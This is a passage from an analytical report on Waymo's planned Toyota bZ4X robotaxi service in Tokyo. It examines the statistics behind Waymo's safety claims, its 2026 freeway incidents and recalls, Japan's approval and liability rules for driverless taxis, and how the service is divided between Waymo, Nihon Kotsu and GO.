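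After that, the bZ4X needs to be driven in conditions that reveal faults in the car itself. A summer in Tokyo would test the computer's cooling, and weeks of ordinary taxi driving would show whether the sensors stay aligned. Waymo also has to check that cars from the Takaoka production line behave like the early test cars, because software settings that work on a hand-built bZ4X would be of little use on production cars that brake slightly differently.

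### How trouble would appear

A long period with safety drivers would be the easiest sign of software trouble for outsiders to see. In Denver, Waymo went from manual driving in September 2025 to empty cars by August 2026, about 11 months. In Tokyo, the cars still had drivers in mid-September 2026, 17 months into the programme. That is not alarming for Waymo's first foreign city, and outsiders could not tell software trouble from a delay in getting a permit.

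If the Jaguars start driving in Tokyo without safety drivers while the Toyotas keep theirs for another year, the new car or its sensors are probably causing the delay. If both models keep their safety drivers, the cause is more likely to be Japanese roads, the permits or Waymo's caution.

Waymo could also reduce the operating domain by opening only wide roads, excluding areas around schools in the afternoon or stopping service in heavy rain. Starting small is normal, so a small first map would be weak evidence of a problem. It would be more worrying if Waymo removed streets it had already been testing, or if the domain stayed the same while the fleet grew. A taxi that avoids every street like the one in the example would have to drop many passengers at the nearest main road.

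Repeated software holds, when Waymo stops using a new version or takes the cars off the road until it has fixed a fault, would be harder to detect because Waymo does not have to announce every hold in a small test fleet. The first visible sign might be that the bZ4Xs disappear from Tokyo for a few weeks. A single hold is a sign that the checks are working, but several for the same fault would suggest that each repair is causing new problems, or that Waymo's simulations don't match Japanese streets well enough to catch them.

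## Judging whether it is safe enough

Outsiders can't see most of the readiness review Waymo will carry out before a bZ4X drives without a human driver, but they can examine the crash record of the cars Waymo already runs in the United States. The safety claims made for the Toyota project are based on that record.

### Three claims in seven months

At the Tokyo press event in March 2026, Panigrahi spoke of a "93% improvement in safety performance", although the Japanese text on Waymo's page has 92%. In September, Mawakana said that Waymo was "over 15 times safer than human drivers". In October, Dolgov gave a figure of "up to 20x". Only Dolgov specified the outcome, serious crash injuries.

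To turn a percentage reduction into a multiple, you divide 100 by the percentage that remains. If Waymo has 82% fewer crashes per mile, 18% remain, and 100 divided by 18 is about 5.6. A 93% reduction gives a multiple of about 14, and a 95% reduction gives 20. Multiples rise quickly as the reduction approaches 100%. Going from 93% to 95% prevents only two more crashes out of every hundred, but it raises the multiple from about 14 to 20.

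| Claim | Reduction | Multiple | Outcome | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 93% (92% in Japanese) | 14 (12.5) | Not stated; 92% matches serious crashes | Probably four areas, to December 2025 |
| September 2026 | Not stated; probably 94% | "Over 15" (94% is about 17) | Not stated; probably serious crashes | Probably five areas, to March 2026 |
| October 2026 | 95% | 20 | Serious injury or death | Five areas, to June 2026 |
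| Waymo's injury figure | 82% | 5.6 | Any reported injury | Five areas, to June 2026 |

The four areas are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and Atlanta is the fifth. The claims were probably all about the same measure at different dates. When Mawakana spoke, the latest analysis was Waymo (2026), published in June, which reported 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles. The 93% is harder to explain, but it may be a slip, since the Japanese text has 92%, the figure Waymo had published for serious crashes.

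### Three serious crashes

The 20-fold figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo reported 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over 271.3 million driverless miles, a reduction of 94.8%. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. In an earlier analysis of 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 92.1%, which implies about 38 expected and again three actual.

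Waymo therefore added about 100 million miles to its analysis without adding any serious crashes. Human drivers would have had around 20 over the same distance. The count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes someone as incapacitated or killed, and it lists the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

One more serious crash would have reduced the multiple from about 19 to 14.5. With three such crashes, the usual 95% range for the underlying number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from 7 to more than 90 times safer on this measure. Even 7 times safer would be very good, though it is well below 20.

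The 82% reduction in injury crashes that Fortune reported in November is a much firmer figure. It implies about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers. By the same calculation, human drivers would have had roughly five to six and a half times as many. The 82% figure is the better single number for how much less often Waymo's cars are in crashes that hurt people.

Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for one to be meaningful. It has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests the cars could prevent many deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and the results depend on how realistic their assumptions are.

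### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo starts with police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because it has too few driverless freeway miles to compare.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo knows how far its own cars drive before a crash, so the fair comparison is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Counting crashes instead would make the human rate look half as high.

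The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. It does not adjust the rate for crashes in which an airbag goes off, because no estimate of underreporting exists for them, or the rate for serious crashes, because they are less likely to go unreported.

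Finally, Waymo adjusts for location, because a taxi service spends much of its time in dense neighbourhoods, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

For its side of the comparison, Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated cars. It counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a Waymo brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide with each other. Police data would also leave out a human driver in that position, so the rule is consistent, but it could hide some of the crashes that an unusually cautious car causes.

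### Objections to the benchmark

#### Choice of roads

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for location, which makes a large difference in San Francisco. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 0.67, a tenth as high. In Los Angeles, the benchmark is 2.49 and Waymo's rate is 0.86, just over a third as high. Waymo's rate varies much less between the five areas than the human rate does, so the size of its advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with.

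*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found a smaller advantage for Waymo over human drivers. It is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its human crash rate covered the whole urban area around San Francisco and was not weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives. That rate was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's rate was also lower in this study, at 0.31, so the human rate was about four times Waymo's instead of ten times.

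Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, since comparing a taxi in the middle of San Francisco with a commuter in a quiet suburb would be unfair. But it relies on a model that still leaves some things out. For example, Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data is only available as a yearly average. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this would make Waymo look less safe by comparison if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than human drivers do.

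#### Unreported crashes

The correction for unreported injury crashes favours Waymo. It raises the human rate by almost half, and it relies on a national estimate from NHTSA that may not be right for each city. Without the correction, the overall human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo would then have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82% fewer, a noticeable change that doesn't alter the conclusion.

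Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% would have been reported. Many of the others were minor bumps that a human driver would have ignored, or that happened while the automated car was standing still.

Researchers counted 64 reportable crashes by driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods make different assumptions and produce crash rates that differ by more than a factor of two. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that comparison is based on only two crashes.

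#### Company authorship

Waymo's employees wrote much of the research behind the benchmark, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Waymo's main defence is that the papers went through peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is stronger evidence because its researchers don't work for Waymo, but they still had to use the mileage Waymo publishes and companies' own crash descriptions, some of which were partly blacked out.

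Insurance claims are another check on safety because people outside the company have a financial reason to file them. Waymo cites a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study, over 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, so newer cars can't explain much of Waymo's advantage.

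Those studies are not fully independent either, because Swiss Re worked on them with Waymo. They also measure something slightly different from Waymo's main analysis, which counts crashes regardless of blame. An insurer normally pays another person's claim when its own customer is to blame, which may be why Waymo does better on claims than in its main analysis. Of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind far more often than they hit the vehicle in front.

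#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always carries at least one person who could get hurt, but a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger is empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos that crashed were empty, and 25 of those crashes caused only property damage.

Empty trips make Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better than its driving, but they can't explain most of the difference. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment. It had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt by an empty car as easily as by a full one.

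#### An average driver is a low bar

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) called that bar "way too low" in a headline about the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues wrote, more mildly, that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a driverless service safe.

Waymo replies that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads. It also uses a tougher standard in its own tests, a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. It can't turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

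Both comparisons are useful, but for different people. A city official who wants fewer people in hospital should compare Waymo with the average driver. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an experienced Nihon Kotsu driver would want to know how Waymo compares with professional taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data is good enough to make that comparison, even in the United States.

### Closed roads, police signals and other failures

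The worst problems of 2026 barely show up in these figures because they happened on freeways or didn't cause a crash.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

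Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets. The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

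Waymo had tried to fix this fault before. It stopped using freeways in May after several cars drove into closed sections, and began to return in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The same fault came back just over three months later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV acted because the incursions had continued despite corrective measures. A repeated failure is more worrying than a single surprising one because it suggests that Waymo misjudged either the cause or how well its repair worked.

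On 20 November, Waymo announced two software recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Both cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

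The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a different count, 3,871 cars, which is the number in Waymo's June recall, so someone has probably confused the two. The same page cites a report that Waymo had already sent out the correction for hand signals. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the closed-lane problem still had no final fix in late November, after robotaxis had entered closed lanes 11 times.

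None of those entries led to a reported collision, but 11 is a small number. Even if each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of getting through all 11 without one would be about 9%. The DMV was right not to wait for a crash, since people work on foot behind the cones.

In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The board investigates why accidents happen and recommends changes, while NHTSA can order a recall. A single minor injury changes Waymo's crash rate very little, but an investigation can show whether the car should have slowed down earlier.

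Other failures never appear in crash data. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, The Verge Today reported. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, no crash database will link the death to the car. Judging whether a robotaxi is safe enough therefore requires at least two records, one of crashes and one of the times it got in the way of people doing dangerous or urgent work.

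### What carries over to Japan

Much of Waymo's advantage comes from things that should help anywhere, such as not having a driver who might be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 86% fewer with cyclists. Tokyo has many intersections and cyclists, so at least some of this advantage should carry over.

The size of the advantage is less certain. None of Waymo's benchmark areas has left-hand traffic, and Waymo says none has much snow. Most of the record comes from Jaguars with the fifth-generation system. Waymo combines all its software and hardware versions in one total, so readers can't tell how well the newer system performs on the Ojai, let alone how well it would perform on a Toyota. Teoh and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to future locations.

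The human crash rate used for comparison will also change. Americans are several times more likely to die in a road crash than people in other rich countries, partly because they drive more. If people in Tokyo crash less per mile than people in San Francisco, Waymo could drive equally well in both cities but have a much smaller advantage in Tokyo. For example, if human drivers in Tokyo had one injury crash per million miles and Waymo kept its American rate of 0.67, Waymo would have 33% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 82% fewer in the US.

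Waymo's safety pages contain no benchmark for human drivers in Japan. To build one the way it did for the United States, Waymo would need police records and traffic estimates for the wards it serves. It would also need a Japanese estimate of the share of crashes that go unreported, because the American estimate of 32% may not apply there.

Tokyo also has excellent trains. When a robotaxi replaces a trip in a human-driven car, the right comparison is with human drivers. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken the train adds a car to the road, and even very safe cars sometimes crash. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause more crashes overall. That argument works only if most of its trips replace other car trips, which is far less certain in Tokyo than in Phoenix.

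The November recalls matter in Japan too. Waymo could start in Tokyo without using expressways, as it did in its American cities, which would delay the closed-lane problem. But its cars would still meet the guards who direct traffic at roadworks, and a car that moves off when it should stay stopped could hit one.

### What a first year in Tokyo could show

Suppose the 100 or so cars Waymo plans for Tokyo all ran without a human driver for a full year and had no serious crashes. If each covered 200 km a day, the fleet would drive 7.3 million km.

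A first year without a serious crash would prove very little. When something hasn't happened over a given distance, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about three divided by that distance. For 7.3 million km, that limit is 0.41 serious crashes per million km. The human benchmark in Waymo's American areas is 0.21 per million miles, or about 0.13 per million km. A fleet three times as dangerous as American drivers could therefore still have a clean first year.

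At the American rate, human drivers would have about one serious crash in 7.3 million km, with a 39% chance of having none. A fleet no safer than they are could easily go a year without a serious crash by luck. If the human rate in Japan is lower than the American one, such a year would be even weaker evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

| Result to show, with no serious crashes | Distance needed | Time for 100 cars |
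|---|---|---|
| Better than a human rate of 0.13 per million km | 23 million km | About 3 years |
| Better than a human rate half as high | 46 million km | About 6 years |
| 20 times better than 0.13 per million km | 460 million km | About 63 years |

A single serious crash would be equally hard to interpret. One crash in 7.3 million km is about the rate for human drivers in the United States, but the true rate could be far better or far worse. The public might also reach a verdict before there is enough data. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise.

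Counting less serious crashes would give an answer sooner. Human drivers would have about 17 injury crashes in 7.3 million km at their American rate, while Waymo would have three at its own American rate. A gap that wide would be hard to attribute to chance. But if the human rate in Tokyo were a third of the American one, the comparison would be six crashes against three, and one year of data would not be enough to show whether Waymo was safer.

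The real first year will also produce less data than this example. Waymo plans to start with a smaller fleet and grow to around 100 cars. Kilometres with a safety driver don't count, because the driver may prevent crashes. If only half the cars were Toyotas, it would take twice as long to collect the same amount of data on the bZ4X.

Waymo could make the first year more useful by publishing its driverless kilometres and crashes in Tokyo separately for each model, along with a Japanese human benchmark. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that even the American reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo is the only company in that study that published its driverless mileage, so it may well do the same in Japan. But if it combined the figures for the Toyotas and Jaguars, a good record for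 one could hide a problem with the other.

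## Getting permission to drive without a human in Japan

A company that wants to run a robotaxi in Japan needs three approvals: one for the driving system, one to drive without a human and one to run a taxi business. If a taxi company leaves the driving to another firm, as Nihon Kotsu may do with Waymo, the two companies need a fourth approval. Nihon Kotsu already runs taxis, but neither it nor Waymo has announced an application for any of the other approvals.

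Waymo has been able to test in Tokyo because a car with a person ready to take over needs far less paperwork than a driverless one. Under the transport ministry's guide for applicants (2024), a Level 2 test needs the usual vehicle inspection and registration, plus any notices and permits that apply. Waymo's supervised cars presumably come under these rules.

### Approving the driving system

The first approval, under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, covers the safety of the car itself. Since an amendment in 2019, the ministry's safety standards have included Level 3 and 4 systems. A regional transport bureau approves each system for stated driving conditions (Kato, AIST research institute, 2023). Those conditions set the outer limits of the car's operating domain.

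The basic standard is short. While the system is driving, it must not endanger other traffic and must keep the people on board safe. The ministry added guidelines in June 2024, and in May 2025 its expert working group recommended making them more specific in *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025). The group proposed four principles:

- The car obeys traffic law.

- It causes no crash as long as other road users obey the law too.

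- It avoids crashes as far as it can even when they don't.

- If it can't avoid a crash, it limits the harm as far as it can.

The group also proposed comparing the car with a "competent and careful human driver". That is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's human benchmark, so an 82% reduction in injury crashes would not be enough to show that the car meets it. Waymo's tests against a model of an always attentive driver are closer to what the group proposed.

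To apply this standard, examiners look at how the car handles a set of risky situations in simulation and on a test track. The economy ministry has prepared 58 basic scenarios and added others with blind spots in the 2025 fiscal year, according to デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's yearly mobility plan. The blind-spot scenarios are meant for situations like a delivery van hiding an oncoming car.

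Waymo might need more permits after its cars are approved, because it keeps changing their software. Japan has a separate permit system for modifying a car by changing its driving software. If Waymo needed a permit for each important update, its Tokyo cars could run older software than its American ones for a while. Waymo has not said how it would handle this.

The rules are also about to change. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards agreed the first international rules for Level 3 and 4 systems on all kinds of road. They cover how the car drives, how its maker organises safety work, and how the maker finds and fixes problems in cars already on the road. The transport ministry expects them to take effect around January 2027, so Waymo could be applying just as Japan moves from its own guidelines to the new rules.

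### The permit to drive without a human

For the second approval, the operator needs a permit under the Road Traffic Act from the prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian body that oversees the local police. Parliament amended the Act in April 2022 to allow Level 4 driving without a driver, which the Act calls "specified automated operation", and the change took effect in April 2023.

The applicant submits an operating plan. Under the National Police Agency's instructions (2024), the plan lists each car's model, registration number, chassis number and dimensions, along with the route, the days and hours of operation, the weather in which the car will run, and whether it will carry people or goods. The commission checks that the car can drive itself under those conditions, that the operator can carry out its duties, and that the service won't seriously obstruct other traffic. The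 service must also benefit local residents. Before granting the permit, the commission must ask the mayors along the route (in Tokyo, the heads of the wards) for their views.

Since the plan identifies individual cars, a permit for Waymo's Jaguars would not automatically cover bZ4Xs that arrived later. A route is also easy to describe for a bus, but a taxi serving seven wards might use thousands of streets, and Japan's existing permits offer little guidance on how a commission would check them all.

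According to Kato, the permit holder must have a supervisor, who either rides in the car or watches it through remote monitoring equipment, and other staff who go to the car when something happens on the road. A Level 4 car has to stop safely by itself, so the supervisor is not a backup driver.

One supervisor can watch several cars, and the government hopes each will eventually watch dozens. That requires a reliable mobile connection, which some Japanese test routes have lacked. At a hearing in May 2026, a member of the government's regulatory reform council said companies found it hard to tell what counts as a constant connection in places such as tunnels, according to 規制改革推進会議's *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録* (2026).

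In the 2025 fiscal year, the National Police Agency also studied the conditions and limits for remote staff who give a stuck driverless car information or advice so that it can carry on. Waymo's remote assistance works in much the same way, so the outcome matters a lot to the company.

### The taxi licence and the fourth approval

The third approval is a taxi licence under the Road Transportation Act, which the transport ministry administers. This law makes a local taxi company valuable to a foreign technology company. Uber, Wayve and Nissan are also working with one on their own Tokyo pilot, for which Hinomaru Kotsu will manage the fleet, Just Auto reported.

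Until 2025, it was unclear how much work a taxi company could hand over to an outside firm. The firm could do "routine tasks", such as opening doors and responding first to an accident, but the ministry had not properly defined the term. The reform that matters most for Waymo came on 31 March 2025, when the ministry issued rules that let a licensed taxi company entrust the running of driverless taxis to a firm without a licence, if the ministry approves the arrangement.

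The contractor must hold the public safety commission's permit or appear in its operating plan, and must be as capable as a taxi company of running the service safely. It reports to the taxi company every day and follows the company's urgent safety orders. The taxi company must also hold roll calls with the contractor's staff who look after passengers, as it does with its own drivers before and after a shift. 全タク連's *TAXI TODAY in Japan 2026* (2026), a booklet from the national taxi federation, notes that taxi companies have been able to hold roll calls remotely with unrelated companies since 2025.

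A taxi company normally needs one operations manager for up to 39 cars at a depot and another for every 40 after that, so Waymo's planned 100 cars would need three. The working group expected driverless fleets to need less of a manager's time, and the ministry decided to set the number of managers case by case for now.

### Who is responsible for what

The taxi company keeps most of the legal responsibility even if another firm does the driving. The third column is partly a guess, because the companies have not published how they will divide the roles.

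| Duty | Who holds it | Under Waymo's Tokyo plan |
|---|---|---|
| Build a car that meets ordinary safety standards | Carmaker | Toyota, for the bZ4X |
| Show that the driving system meets the Level 4 standard | Whoever applies for its approval | Waymo, Toyota or both |
| Follow the operating plan and appoint the supervisor | Holder of the commission's permit | Waymo or Nihon Kotsu |
| Answer to passengers and the transport ministry | Taxi company | Nihon Kotsu |
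| Compensate people hurt in a crash | Taxi company, which can then claim from others | Nihon Kotsu and its insurer |

If the taxi company or its contractor breaks the rules, the ministry can take cars off the road, suspend or cancel the taxi licence, or end the contractor's approval. Nihon Kotsu could therefore lose part of its main business because of software it didn't write.

### What happens after a crash

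Suppose a driverless bZ4X run by Waymo for Nihon Kotsu hits a cyclist in Minato ward and breaks her leg. The remote supervisor calls an ambulance and the police and sends staff to the scene. Waymo also has to contact Nihon Kotsu, and the two companies decide how the passenger will finish the trip.

The cyclist can claim compensation from Nihon Kotsu under the Automobile Liability Security Act, the law behind Japan's compulsory car insurance. She doesn't have to find out whether a sensor, a map or a line of code was to blame. To avoid paying, Nihon Kotsu would have to prove that it took proper care, that she or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect.

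The working group made this defence even harder for robotaxi companies to use. If Waymo failed to update the map or the software, that would count against Nihon Kotsu, which has a duty to supervise its contractor. A car that drove dangerously because of a wrong map or a lost connection might also count as defective. The passenger is never liable as an operator, and Waymo normally wouldn't be either, because the group compared a contractor to an employed taxi driver.

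Waymo could still end up paying. Nihon Kotsu can recover its losses from a contractor that caused them, and if both are at fault, their contract must make Waymo jointly liable to the victim. Nihon Kotsu's insurer could also seek compensation from the carmaker, but working out whether Toyota's brakes or Waymo's software had failed might take years, and the cyclist should not have to wait for that. Criminal responsibility is less settled. In November 2025, the transport ministry listed it as a matter the justice ministry was examining.

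Accident investigation is the weakest part of the system. A foundation called ITARDA investigates crashes of automated cars, but it has no legal power to demand evidence. In its only investigation up to May 2025, it could not properly question everyone involved.

The working group wanted to give the job to the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates air, rail and shipping accidents and can order people to hand over evidence. The board would investigate crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or could have, as well as dangerous offences such as running a red light. It would question foreign companies through their Japanese partners.

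In July 2026 the government was still considering what legislation this would need. If Waymo starts service in Tokyo before such a law is in place, the police could investigate a serious crash as a possible crime, but no independent body would have the power to demand Waymo's driving records solely to learn how to prevent similar crashes.

### How earlier approvals went

Japan had issued 12 permits for specified automated operation by May 2026. The first nine went to buses, shuttles and carts. In July, the government said robotaxis were still in trials, with some companies aiming to start business in the 2027 fiscal year, which ends in March 2028.

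The first permit went to Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture, in spring 2023. Its small carts run at no more than 12 km/h along about two kilometres of a former railway line, and they don't run at night or in thick fog. A taxi in Shibuya would have to deal with far more than these carts do.

Kashiwa, near Tokyo, is a better comparison because its bus shares the road with ordinary traffic. The bus received its permits in December 2025 and began Level 4 service in January 2026, using information sent by traffic lights. But the national project behind it had been running since 2021. A bus also follows a fixed route, so engineers can study each difficult junction and install equipment there, which Waymo couldn't do across seven wards.

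Official reviews used to take about 11 months, according to the transport ministry (2024). At that speed, Waymo would have to apply by the end of January 2027 to get an answer that year. The ministry has since tried to shorten the process by publishing standard forms, reusing the results of earlier reviews and holding some site inspections online. It has also assigned officials to help applicants through the process. These measures should help, but Waymo's application will probably be more complicated than any before it.

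In March 2026 the government chose 13 areas for early commercial service. In many of them, people still had to take over the driving at station forecourts, on right turns and around parked cars and bicycles. Waymo has far more experience with such situations than the Japanese bus projects, but it still has to show the commission that its cars can handle them in Tokyo.

Waymo wrote in September that it was "working closely with government ministries to secure the necessary permits and licenses", and that a 2027 launch depended on national and local approval, but it did not name a permit or give an application date. The only Tokyo permit on the government's list in May was for Ōta ward, where a shuttle runs near Haneda Airport. Waymo therefore had no driverless permit at that time, and it has announced none since.

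### Whether a Toyota has an easier path

The first steps toward permission should be slightly easier for a car built at Takaoka, because Toyota sells the ordinary bZ4X in Japan and the ministry is already familiar with most of the vehicle. A Japanese-built Toyota also doesn't need the extra notice required for cars imported outside the maker's usual channels. The taxi version may still need the notice for prototypes, depending on how much Toyota changes.

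There is little evidence of an advantage beyond that, as foreign vehicles can also get permits. The shuttle at Haneda, made by the French company Navya, received a Level 4 permit even though it has no steering wheel. In Matsuyama, the bus company Iyotetsu planned to run a bus from the Chinese company WeRide at Level 4 on a 7.4 km loop from January 2026, according to the communications ministry (総務省).

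Since February 2026, under a trade agreement with Washington, Japan has accepted cars built and certified in the United States without further tests, according to its transport ministry. That could help if Waymo ever wanted to bring the Hyundai IONIQ 5, which is built in Georgia, to Tokyo, but it would not help with the Jaguars, which came from Austria. The ministry's summary does not mention automated driving, so Waymo's system would presumably need approval in any of these cars.

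In its 2026 mobility plan, the Japanese government warns that foreign control of automated driving could expose the country to cyberattacks, send important data abroad and worsen its trade balance in digital services. Using a Toyota car doesn't remove those risks, because the driving software would still be American. But the government also mentions the Toyota–Waymo partnership in the plan as an example of how carmakers can bring automated driving to market faster and at lower cost.

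Toyota's name may reassure ward mayors and other officials, but no Japanese authority has said it will. The public safety commission has to judge how the car drives in Tokyo, and building it in Aichi gives Waymo no obvious advantage in that decision.

### Government targets

The government wants automated driving mainly because Japan is running short of bus, taxi and lorry drivers. In January 2026 the cabinet set a target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by the 2030 fiscal year. Waymo's planned 100 cars would be 1% of that.

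An earlier target was to have driverless services in about 50 areas around fiscal 2025 and in at least 100 by 2027. More than 60 places held trials in 2025, but most trials were short or covered a small area, so the 12 permits are a better measure of progress. The transport ministry once expected robotaxis in 2026.

It is now putting more pressure on the projects it pays for. Local governments can get four-fifths of their costs covered, up to ¥400 million for the most promising projects, but they must reach Level 4 along the whole route by March 2028 or repay part of the money. Waymo can't apply for this subsidy itself, so the deadline doesn't directly affect its Tokyo service.

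### What the police, residents and taxi companies want

The police insist that automated cars obey the same traffic law as everyone else. Developers broadly accept this, but they have found places where following the law strictly causes problems. Tier IV, a Japanese self-driving company, gave an example from Shiojiri at the May hearing. Local drivers who turn left towards the railway station go directly into the second lane, because they have to turn right almost immediately. Tier IV's vehicle keeps to the left edge, as the law requires, and then has to change lanes twice in a short distance. Other drivers don't expect this, and Tier IV believes it could cause a crash.

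Some rules are also too vague to program. A driver may not change lanes if it would force another car to brake suddenly, but the law doesn't define "suddenly" in numbers. Developers have sent the police about 80 such cases since a consultation scheme began in October 2025. In one answer, the police confirmed that a car may cross the striped area before a right-turn lane when the queue is long. Waymo will need many such answers for Tokyo, and if it wants to expand, the answers need to be the same in every prefecture. The National Police Agency told the hearing that it was coordinating with local forces to prevent conflicting rules.

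Residents have a say mainly through their mayors. A mayor might reasonably ask what happens when a driverless car stops in a narrow street and an ambulance can't get past. The commission has to consider obstruction even if no mayor raises it, so Waymo's record of blocking roads in the United States could matter as much in Tokyo as its crash record.

The taxi industry's national federation took part in the rule-making as an observer on the transport ministry's working group, and its 2026 booklet covers robotaxis in its pages on traffic safety. Nihon Kotsu's president, Yasuharu Wakabayashi, said in September that robotaxis would exist alongside human-driven taxis and help with future driver shortages. Taxi drivers may be more worried than Wakabayashi, whose company expects to run robotaxis. The licensing rules give taxi companies a strong position for now, because Waymo needs either a licensed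 partner or a licence of its own.

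## Running a paid service in Tokyo

Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO agreed on 14 September 2026, six weeks before the announcement with Toyota, to prepare a commercial driverless taxi service in Tokyo. They intend to carry their first public riders in 2027. Waymo says that date depends on approval from national and local authorities, and on the companies finishing their checks of the technology and their joint operations. People will be able to book in either the GO app or Waymo's app. The service will start with a small fleet, whose size the companies have not given, and grow gradually to around 100 cars in "key Tokyo neighborhoods".

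Waymo has changed its plans for Tokyo more than once. When it announced its tests there in December 2024, it said it had no plans to serve riders (thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2024). In March 2026, Panigrahi said a launch could be ready in a few months, which The Road to Autonomy took to mean July or August. Both months passed without a launch, so 2027 is best read as a target.

It is also unclear whether the first rides will be a commercial service or a trial. GO's president, Hiroshi Nakajima (not Toyota's Hiroki Nakajima), said the companies were launching "as a full commercial service". But 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026) described a trial operation with the first cars. Nakajima's statement deserves more weight because his company is running the launch, though Waymo gave free rides in the Ojai before it charged for them.

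### Who does what

The three companies have divided the main jobs but haven't said publicly who will do some of the practical ones. The first five rows of this table are based on Waymo and 环球网, and the last three are guesses.

| Job | Company |
|---|---|
| Driving system and fleet management software | Waymo |
| Booking | GO and Waymo, each through its own app |
| Design of the ride from start to finish, and contact with taxi operators | GO |
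| Daily operations and depots | Nihon Kotsu |
| Support for local users | Nihon Kotsu |
| Cleaning and charging | Probably Nihon Kotsu, as part of running the depots |
| Roadside help | Probably Nihon Kotsu |
| Remote assistance | Probably Waymo |

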